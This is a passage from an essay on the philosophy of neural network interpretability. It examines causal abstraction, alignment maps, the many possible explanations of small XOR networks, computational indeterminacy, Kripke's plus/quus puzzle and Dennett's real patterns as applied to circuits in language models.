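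Chalmers then showed that adding these requirements isn't enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the successive clock states A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, we label them C, D and whatever follows D. If someone had set the dial to 2, the object would have gone from C to D. We can label the states this way for any machine without inputs, so an object with only a clock and a dial meets the requirements for implementing all of them.

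Chalmers's solution was to require structured states. A computation's state should be a list of values, like the digits in a register, and each value must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Those parts must also affect each other as the computation's rules specify. This requirement rules out the rock. It also suits neural networks well, because researchers can test it by changing one part of a network and seeing how the others respond.

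Not everyone accepted the reply. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a more modest version of Putnam's argument, on which any open system goes through the same states as one particular run of a machine. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and argues that we should give up the theory of mind it threatens anyway. But these arguments are about minds, and someone explaining a network still has to say what it would do with other inputs, since that is most of what an explanation is for. A more worrying objection, which *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) traces to Putnam, is that someone free to group physical states in any way can match even the full set of "what if" facts.

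### Intervene, then translate

Geiger and colleagues make Chalmers's idea more precise with the theory of causal abstraction. They treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models, meaning a set of variables and a rule that computes each variable from others. A network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. To intervene on a model is to override one of these rules, for example by fixing an activation at 0. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if

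τ(Run(L after intervention i)) = Run(H after intervention ω(i)).

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The two results must agree for every intervention that ω covers.

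Their example comes from psychology. An experimenter shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation in one pair, "same" or "different", is also the relation in the other. Two circles and two stars match, and so do a circle with a star and a square with a triangle. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, an obvious algorithm is:

- B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
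- B₂ is 1 if the last two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also write down a small ReLU network for this task. Its first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

As in the earlier network that computes distances, p = h₁ + h₂ is the distance between the first two inputs, and q = h₃ + h₄ is the distance between the last two. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

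y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

An output of zero means that C is 1, and a positive output means that C is 0:

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Before the last ReLU | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

If the last two weights were +0.99 instead of −0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer that the relations differ. The terms with 0.99 also let the network handle most other numbers. For the pairs (3, 5) and (1, 8), the distances are 2 and 7. Their difference is 5 and 0.99 times their sum is 8.91. Since 5 − 8.91 is negative, the network correctly treats both pairs as "different".

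To match the algorithm to the network, we read B₁ as 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and read B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The second layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm. We can test the match on the input (1, 0, 1, 1), where the first pair differs, the second doesn't, and y is 0.01. If we swap in the values of h₁ and h₂ from an input that starts with 0, 0, the output drops to 0. In the algorithm, changing B₁ from 0 to 1 likewise changes C from 0 to 1.

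This kind of swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result. The usual score is

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the predicted output / all swaps tested.

The network passes the test for all 16 × 16 = 256 choices of an input and a donor for B₁, so its accuracy is 100%.

The test can also rule out an algorithm that always gives the right answer. One such algorithm, for binary inputs, compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results agree. The network can't be implementing it, because (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set all four first-layer neurons to zero, so we can't tell from the hidden layers whether the first and third inputs are equal.

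The match can fail for activations that no input produces. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, for example, our rule counts the first pair as the same because the activations are equal. But if the second pair is also equal, the network outputs 0.02, which means the relations differ. Geiger and colleagues avoid this by leaving the translation undefined for values that never occur. Experimenters have to be more careful, because a swap in a large network can easily produce activations that no text would.

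### When a variable has no neurons of its own

The small network keeps B₁ and B₂ in separate neurons because someone designed it that way. In networks trained on a version of the same task, Geiger and others couldn't find a separate group of neurons for each variable, but they found both variables after rotating the space of activations.

For example, suppose the sum of two neurons' activations is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and their difference represents the second pair in the same way. The activations (1, 0) then mean that both pairs match, and (−1, 0) means that neither does. Swapping one neuron's activation can't change one variable without changing the other. But we can convert the activations to their sum and difference, swap only the sum, and convert back. If we start from (1, 0) and take the sum from (−1, 0), we get a sum of −1 and a difference of 1, so the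 new activations are (0, −1). Apart from scale and sign, this conversion is a rotation.

The alignment map is the function that does the conversion. In large models, researchers usually find it by distributed alignment search, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes as learning a rotation, then copying part of the rotated activations from one input to another. Training leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the rotation, until the copied activations have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The score therefore depends on both the network and a map that was trained to make the score high.

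Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of it after some allowed translation, so much depends on which translations we allow. They describe another circuit for the equality task, in which one gate tests whether the first pair is the same and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No gate tests the second pair, but we can define B₂ as 1 when the two gates agree. If the first pair is the same, the first gate is 1, and the final answer is 1 exactly when the second pair is the same. If the first pair is different, both gates' values are reversed, so they still agree exactly when the second pair is the same. To set B₁ to 1 without changing B₂, we would have to fix the first gate at 1 and rewire the other to test only the second pair. If we allow translations this liberal, the circuit implements the original algorithm,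 although most people would say that it works differently.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions also doesn't tell us where in the network a variable is. Locating variables further requires each one to have its own separate block of the network. Even then, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), there can be more than one valid alignment map between the same network and algorithm.

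### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. They proved that under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
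- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to have a place for each of the algorithm's variables, with room to spare in every layer.
- The network already gives the right answer for every input.

The proof roughly works by building a map that converts each layer's activations into new numbers. Because different inputs produce different activations, the map can make each new number enough to identify the input on its own. Suppose we run input 42 and replace its first number with the one from input 17. No single input produces the resulting combination, so whoever builds the map is free to convert it back to activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts for this swap. Doing this for every possible swap gives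 a perfect score.

This is close to what Putnam did with the rock, since the map's builder uses the desired result to choose the labels. But here the variables have separate places, and the "what if" predictions come true, so Chalmers's requirements don't prevent it. The theorem does not cover every network. The small equality network, for example, loses information in its first layer, so no map of this kind can make it implement the rival algorithm. Transformers are less likely to be excluded for this reason, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly keeps all the information about its input, if we ignore rounding.

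A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, and Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting. They therefore also trained alignment maps. On the equality task, with inputs made of lists of numbers, linear maps scored much lower in a small network's third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find early in the network. But nonlinear maps scored close to perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored above 80%. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, however, every type of map stayed at around 50%, probably because even the nonlinear maps weren't powerful enough.

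Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the task of finishing a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in all four models when the weights were still random. A random model can't do the task, so the map must have supplied what the model lacked. In the smallest model, the map's error hardly fell for thousands of training steps and then dropped suddenly, much as it does in small networks that learn modular addition. This suggests that the map was learning part of the task.

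### Linear maps only

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation can't test whether two names match, so it has much less room to do the algorithm's work. Sutter and colleagues ran an experiment that supports this, although they don't present it as a solution. The task was to compute

(a and b) or (b and c), which always equals b and (a or c),

where a, b and c each record whether a pair of inputs is equal. The left-hand formula computes two "and"s and combines them, while the right-hand one keeps b separate and computes "a or c". Sutter and colleagues trained one network so that swaps in particular neurons had the effects predicted by the left-hand formula, and another network to match the right-hand formula. Linear maps gave a nearly perfect score to the algorithm that each network had learned. The rival algorithm scored about 75% in one network and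 65% in the other. Nonlinear maps gave almost perfect scores to both algorithms in both networks.

This is good evidence for linear maps, because we know which answer is right. But the training had put the variables in particular neurons, where a linear map can easily isolate them, and other networks may not store their variables so accessibly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the symbol's position, which a rotation alone can't separate. They knew of no nonlinearly stored variable that causes a pretrained large language model's behaviour, so linear maps are a reasonable starting point for those models. But it would be odd to make linearity part of what "implement" means, because a program still implements its algorithm after a programmer compresses its data.

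Failed searches for an algorithm's variables are hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry digit in two versions of a language model, from different stages of post-training. The researchers trained a rotation on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems, then tested it on 64 new pairs. Swapping the supposed carry produced exactly the predicted answer for one of the 64 pairs in one version and eight in the other. The models may not use a carry digit in this way, they may store it nonlinearly or in another place, or the training may have failed to find the right rotation.

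High scores can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

### Charging for complexity

We could penalize complicated mappings rather than ban them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2019 proposal by Millhouse to prefer mappings that a short computer program can carry out. A mapping that has the rock running a word processor would do badly on this test, because its list of labels would be about as long as a record of everything the word processor did.

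The Pythia results suggest that a map's complexity is informative, because the map had less to compute as the model learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

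But researchers would need a way to measure complexity and decide how much accuracy justifies a given amount of it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures complexity in bits. Its example is a classifier for animals and colours with 4 × 64 = 256 weights. At 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each of three elements in a diagram of the model, the total is 2,096 bits. Splitting the classifier into meaningful parts reduces this to 1,744. The same method could be applied to alignment maps, but researchers would have to choose how many bits to assign to each part of a map. A rotation of 1,024 activations has 523,776 adjustable angles, so by that count it could easily be more complex than a small nonlinear map. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that there is no principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Sutter and colleagues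 add that researchers never settled much the same debate about classifiers that read information from activations.

The encyclopedia also describes another restriction, which Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024. A physical state that stands for a computational state shouldn't reveal more about the course of the computation than the computational state does. The rock's temperature breaks this rule because it reveals whether the machine is at 0 for the first or second time. The serial numbers in Sutter and colleagues' proof also break it, since the number that stands for "same" also identifies the whole input. Applied strictly, though, the rule might exclude too much. In the small equality network, h₁ = 1 means that the first pair differs, but it also reveals that the first input was larger.

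### Does the map work on new inputs?

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the translation between them is very contrived, because the algorithm still correctly predicts the effect of every translated intervention. But they don't think such an implementation necessarily explains the network well. People who study a network see only a small part of its behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, including after further training. If a child matches pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by testing each pair for sameness, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows as well. An algorithm with a contrived translation gives us no reason to expect the same of a network, because the translation may not apply to arrows at all.

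Sutter and colleagues' own results support this view. In their main language experiment, the test sentences were new but could include names from the map's training. When the test used entirely different names, it separated the 410-million-parameter model that had learned the task from the one with random weights. Even complex maps failed on the random model, while on the trained model nonlinear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well.

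It's unclear whether this would also separate two algorithms for the same task, because they tried only one algorithm with the new names. New inputs of the same kind are not enough. In the experiment with "and" and "or", the test inputs were new lists of random numbers, yet nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms. A harder test would use inputs that differ systematically from those used to train the map. For example, if a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, one could train the map on prices in dollars and test it on prices in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which variables found with linear maps helped predict when a model would get such variants right.

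Researchers can also check whether a swap leaves the network in a state it would normally reach. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how far the activations after a swap are from natural ones, and compares this with how well the map works on new kinds of input. This matters because the perfect score in the proof depends on swaps that put the network in states it never reaches on its own.

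Geiger et al. and Sutter et al. disagree about whether a perfect score with an unrestricted map shows that a network implements an algorithm, but they agree that such a score explains very little. I think it is more useful to reserve "implements" for a stronger claim that specifies the kind of map and the range of inputs. For example, a researcher could say that a model implements an algorithm for sums below 100, under a rotation that also works on sums not used to search for it. The same search should fail on a model with random weights, and rival algorithms should score lower with maps of the same kind. The compiled transformers would easily pass these tests, because the compiler determines which entries hold which variable.

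Sasaki and colleagues' swapping experiment on comparing lengths used causal abstraction this way, applying the same test to several rival explanations. An explanation is then less likely to come out ahead only because the map is powerful, since its rivals are tested with equally powerful maps. But the comparison can only rank explanations that someone has thought of, and more than one may pass.

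## Which description fixes what the model computes?

More than one algorithm can pass the same tests as a description of the same network, so it isn't obvious which description fixes what the network computes. "What the network computes" can also mean either the function, which pairs inputs with outputs, or the procedure by which the network gets from an input to its output.

The architecture and weights determine the function, apart from small differences due to rounding. Anyone who has them can run the network on any text and check whether a circuit gives the same answer. In the task with Mary and John, for example, the procedure that researchers found would leave no name to output when both names occur twice, but GPT-2 small usually still ranks the right name higher. In such cases the circuit is a wrong account of the model.

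The weights also determine every activation and what would happen if we changed one. So they determine the procedure too, if we describe it as a series of multiplications and additions. It is harder to say whether they determine the procedure when we describe it in steps such as "find the repeated name" or "carry the 1".

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

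They first looked for circuits by testing every combination of neurons and connections with everything else removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then tried to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as "A or B". A reading counted if a dividing line could separate each neuron's activations into the zeros and ones its gate requires. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

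They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its variables. They tested two algorithms and counted a mapping as perfect if every interchange intervention gave the output the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one reading, and fewer than 2% had only one mapping. The researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time, so the true number of readings is higher.

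Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. The researchers had expected this, since a network that learns more tasks has fewer neurons for each one. Language models learn a huge number of tasks but also have far more neurons, so it's unclear which effect would be stronger.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But they had deliberately given those last layers only three neurons each, so this is only partly a test of a larger network. They accept that language models may differ from their examples, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

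Wrong explanations are also unusually hard to rule out on XOR, because it has only four possible inputs and so few cases where two explanations could differ.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement as well. For another XOR network of the same size, the researchers listed 56 formulas that compute XOR, and interchange interventions ruled out all but four. Two of the survivors are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

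not [(A and B) or not (A or B)].

The first formula means "at least one, but not both", and the second means "neither both nor none". They fit the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0. The other two surviving formulas repeat the check that at least one input is 1, and they also differ from each other only in their labels. The four formulas therefore describe one procedure, with or without a redundant step.

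### One device, two functions

Philosophers have long discussed this problem with labels, which they call computational indeterminacy. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate that gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
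| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for 1 and OR if low voltage stands for 1, and nothing inside the gate determines which voltage stands for 1.

The same can happen with arithmetic. Another of their examples is a box that adds two voltages, so that 2 volts and 3 volts give 5 volts. If each voltage is the base-10 logarithm of a number, the same box multiplies 100 by 1,000 and gets 100,000. Fresco and colleagues think that a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects can also be described as either adding or multiplying.

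Some functions, such as NOT, don't have this problem because they stay the same when we exchange 0 and 1. They become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Of the roughly 4.3 billion functions from five binary inputs to one binary output, only 65,536 stay the same.

We can choose a label by looking at how people or other parts of a machine use the device. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, imagines connecting such a gate to a robotic arm with pressure sensors on its left and right sides. If high voltage represents pressure, a high output from the gate in the table means there is pressure on both sides, and AND explains when the arm moves. If low voltage represents pressure instead, a low output means there is pressure on at least one side, and OR is the better explanation. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

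The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she argues that the two arms differ because the gate receives different voltages in each, which is a fact about causes rather than representation. She thinks that specifying how the gate responds to each voltage fully determines what it computes.

Dewhurst takes a similar view in *Individuation Without Representation* (2016), identifying a computation by its voltages alone. The gate in the table differs from its mirror image, which gives a low voltage only if both inputs are low, and an engineer with both gates in one machine could tell them apart. Whether to call one of them AND is a separate matter. But on this view, a machine that distinguishes three voltage ranges never performs the same computation as a machine that distinguishes two, even if people use both for adding. Dewhurst admits that his argument might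 imply that no two physical machines ever perform the same computation. In *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir warned that this kind of view might undermine the idea of computational equivalence. Dewhurst's view would also be awkward for neural networks, because multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its output weight by ten would change the computation.

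People have already settled what a language model's input and output tokens mean. The token "62", for example, stands for sixty-two because that is how people write the number. No such convention exists for the neurons inside the network. If we swap an internal neuron's labels, we can adjust the description of every later neuron to match, and the new explanation makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. This indeterminacy is real but harmless, like the choice between recording a debt as a positive or a negative number.

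### Where to draw the line

The choice of which states to group together matters more than the choice of labels. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish the two in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. Suppose a device has low, medium and high voltages. It gives a low output if both inputs are low, a high output if both are high, and a medium output otherwise. If we count medium as 1 along with high, the device computes OR. If we count medium as 0 along with low, it computes AND. High counts as 1 and low as 0 in both cases, so the difference comes from the grouping rather than the labels.

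Neurons in a network are open to the same choice because their activations vary continuously. In the XOR network for which Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas, one first-layer neuron behaves like this:

| Inputs | Activation | Line at −0.003 | Line at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | in between | 1 | 0 |
| Neither is 1 | highest | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "not both" with the lower dividing line and "neither" with the higher one. The researchers list 24 readings of one circuit that contains this neuron, 12 for each line.

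Both readings are true, but each leaves something out. The neuron distinguishes three cases, so its activation roughly counts the inputs that are 0. Méloux and colleagues allowed only readings with two values, so their method turned a single fact about the neuron into two rival explanations. A reading with three values would cover both. This supports Dewhurst's approach of recording every difference a device responds to before deciding what to call it, but in a large model such a record could become nearly as long as the list of activations.

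### Did the model add badly, or compute something else?

GPT-J got 8,050 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 right (80.5%). We could say that it adds but makes 1,950 mistakes, or that it computes without mistakes a different function, which agrees with addition on 8,050 of the sums.

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a puzzle of this kind famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" to mean another function, which Kripke calls quus:

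x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the person's earlier answers fit both functions. Kripke asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

Kripke gives two reasons why it isn't enough to say that the person would have answered 125 if asked earlier. First, nobody can add numbers that are too long to read in a lifetime, so a person's possible answers don't cover all of addition. Second, people make mistakes. If what a person means is whatever they would answer, then someone who regularly forgets to carry is correctly computing something else rather than adding badly, and no answer could be wrong. He thought that machines have the same problem, because a machine can break down, and whether it has done so depends on what its designer intended it to do.

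Part of the puzzle is easier for a network. If nobody has tested a model on numbers above 57, we can run it on them, and the weights determine the answer to every question that fits into its input. So we can find out which outputs it would give. We still can't tell from the weights alone which of those outputs are mistakes. A very small network shows this:

output = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 99)

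The network gives 62 − 0 = 62 for 37 and 25, and 110 − 11 = 99 for 60 and 50. We know the function and every step of the procedure. The answer 99 is a mistake if the network is part of a cash register, but correct if it keeps the score in a game where nobody can have more than 99 points.

Whether an answer is a mistake depends on what we compare it with. If a fault in a chip changes an activation and the model answers 52 for 37 + 25, the machine has failed to carry out the tensor operations. If the chip works perfectly and the model still answers 52, the operations are correct but the sum is wrong. The standard in the second case comes from the people who want to use the model for addition. Training doesn't straightforwardly provide that standard, because basic training rewards a model for predicting text, and in a document full of a child's arithmetic mistakes, 52 could be the best prediction.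 Later training that rewards correct answers brings what the model is trained to do closer to addition, but the developers decide which answers to reward.

Even so, a network's internal workings can make one description more useful than another. If researchers found a neuron that detects numbers of at least 57 and makes the model answer 5, quus would be a good description of what the model does. If a model instead combined the last digit of the sum with a rough estimate of the sum's size, an estimate that was too low could make it answer 52 instead of 62. The same steps would produce the right answer when the estimate was better, so "it adds, using an imprecise estimate" would explain both the successes and the failures. A list of all 10,000 outputs would state the function exactly but wouldn't explain either.

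Some readings of the XOR network differ in the same way as plus and quus. In the circuit with 24 readings, one second-layer neuron receives "not both" from one neuron and "neither" from another. Méloux and colleagues found that this second-layer neuron can be read as copying "not both" or as computing "not both or neither". The two rules would give different outputs only if "neither" were 1 while "not both" was 0, which is impossible because the network's two inputs would have to be both 0 and both 1 at once.

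Researchers can test the network in a way they can't test Kripke's person. They can set the first neuron to its value for two ones and the second to its value for two zeros, then see what the later neuron does. If its activation is above the dividing line, the neuron follows the rule with "or", and otherwise it copies. The weights already determine the result. Méloux and colleagues' test for readings couldn't detect the difference because it used only combinations of activations that occur naturally. One could object that an unnatural combination isn't evidence of how the network normally works, but then the two rules don't differ in normal operation, and either describes it equally well.

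### Does there have to be one explanation?

One response to this variety is to choose the level of description before comparing explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proves that this is necessary. If any level is allowed, we can describe any model as a single step from input to output. Any two models with the same outputs then share an explanation, and we can no longer distinguish the function a model computes from the procedure it uses.

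Its main example is checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One procedure sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate, since a repeated number would put two odd or two even numbers side by side. Another replaces each number with a count of how many numbers in the list are smaller, then looks for repeated counts. The researchers wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. The 600 networks have different weights but compute nearly the same function. So there is one explanation if we describe the function, two if we ask only whether a network sorts or counts, six if we describe the written procedures, and 600 if we list the weights.

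They also developed a way to test whether two models share a procedure without first finding out what it is. For each model, they make variants by changing components that don't matter for the task. If one model's activations are no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, the two models probably share a procedure. The resulting score is close to 1 for models that share a procedure and close to 0 for models that don't. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score is therefore graded, which suits a question whose answer depends on the level of description.

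The researchers also applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Comparisons within a family averaged 0.73 or 0.92, depending on the family, while comparisons between the two families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families used different circuits. The scores within families also suggest that researchers could sometimes study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

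Even at a fixed level, a model can run more than one procedure. The same paper describes how to combine two models with identical outputs into a third that runs both and averages their results. If one half sorts and the other counts, each account correctly describes part of the combined model.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers shouldn't expect a single correct way to divide a network into parts. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, which produces a longer or shorter list of features depending on the experimenter's choices. In a longer list, a feature for punctuation might split into separate features for commas and full stops. Williams and colleagues point out that this variation is a problem only if there is one true list, though many researchers treat it as a sign that they haven't found the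 true features yet. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells or molecules without asking which of these is the real animal. Researchers who want to control a model's outputs may likewise need to divide it differently from researchers who want to predict how it will behave on new inputs.

This is a good answer when the descriptions are compatible, such as when one describes sorting by counting smaller numbers and the other specifies how to count them. It helps less with the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of explanation fixed. If two explanations predict different outputs for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong, even if both are useful. But some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues call incompatible don't conflict in this way. They count two explanations as incompatible if the explanations place the same variable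 in different neurons, but a network can easily store the same information twice.

Stricter tests can remove some of the remaining candidates. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the smallest circuit, but found that size didn't single out one explanation, and they saw no good reason to reject a very different account for using one more neuron. They suggest instead that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, and that researchers should have to justify leaving a component out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as neuroscientists often do.

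Even these demands may leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms describe motion differently but predict the same experimental results. When two explanations of a network agree about every possible intervention, no experiment on the network can tell them apart, and researchers can use whichever is more convenient. But if they disagree about even one intervention, the weights determine which prediction is right.

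## Are approximate circuits idealizations or real patterns?

Almost every published circuit for a language model leaves out components that affect the model's output. We can read such a circuit as an idealization, a description that people know is false in some respects but use because it explains or simplifies. We can also read it as what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a real pattern, a regularity that exists in the network even though it has exceptions. The choice affects whether researchers treat the remaining error as noise they can ignore or as a sign that they missed something.

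### Bar codes and gliders

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way to predict what people will do. He began with six pictures, each with 10 rows of 90 dots. A program printed the same black and white bars, each ten dots wide, in every picture and changed some dots at random, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst, where nobody can see any bars.

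Dennett's test is compression. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. It can be cheaper to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit, which with the most efficient code takes roughly this many bits:

| Dots changed | 1% | 10% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the exceptions | 73 | 422 | 730 | 823 | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few more bits. With 25% noise, the pattern still saves almost a fifth of the bits, and with 50% it saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description. Stich's argument about symbols left open how rough an approximation can get before we stop believing in it, and Dennett's test makes the answer a matter of degree.

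The description also can't rely on a hidden code book. We could name the pictures A to F and send someone the letter D, but a code with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long.

Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and all others turn off. This rule determines everything that happens, much as the tensor description does for a network. But anyone who watches the grid soon notices gliders, groups of five cells that return to the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. To predict where a glider will be after 400 steps, we can move it 100 cells along the diagonal, which takes far less work than applying the rule to each cell 400 times. It is also riskier, because the prediction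 fails if the glider hits something.

### Does a circuit compress anything?

A list of a circuit's components is much shorter than a full description of the circuit. We can name the 26 attention heads in the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" in fewer than 100 bits, but to run the circuit we also need the weights of those heads and of all the MLPs, which are more than 60 million numbers.

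The procedure the heads supposedly carry out is much shorter: find the names, drop the repeated one, and output the other. Suppose this procedure predicts which name the model prefers in 990 of 1,000 sentences. Listing the model's choices takes 1,000 bits, while listing the exceptions takes about 81. That leaves about 919 bits for stating the procedure, which is more than enough. So the model's choices contain a real pattern by Dennett's test.

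However, it is only a pattern in the model's answers. The same three steps would compress the answers of any model that gets these sentences right, whatever happens inside it. To support a claim about mechanism, the data must include activations and the results of interventions, but Dennett gives no rule for choosing the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also link understanding to compression, but they note that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. Beyond compression, they ask that the intermediate results in an explanation closely match the network's activations at each layer.

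### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy picture. Jones predicts from a simple pattern of bars and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5% of the time. Both can get rich. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones can reply that it is quicker to use and allows more bets.

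Dennett also thinks that two interpretations of the same person could both be short and reliable but disagree about particular cases, some of them important. Each might predict some of these cases correctly, with no pattern in its successes that would help improve either interpretation. Dennett thinks that no further fact would then make one of them correct. The same could happen with two explanations of a network. The weights determine which explanation is right about any single intervention where they disagree, but if each is right about half the time, that doesn't make either one better overall.

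If the observer chooses how to split data into pattern and noise, patterns can seem subjective. One objection is that any data can be split in infinitely many ways, so if one of the resulting patterns is real, all of them are. Requiring patterns to compress the data rules out most of them, because most splits make the description longer, but it can still leave many.

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). A real pattern must help predict data beyond the data used to find it, and it must carry information that we can't get more efficiently from other patterns. For example, they deny that someone's left nostril, the capital of Namibia and Miles Davis's last trumpet solo together make up an object, because tracking them together gives us no more information than tracking each separately. A circuit that works only on the texts used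 to find it would fail the first condition. Separate circuits for copying rare words and common words would fail the second if a single mechanism copies both, as the experiments on Pythia models suggest.

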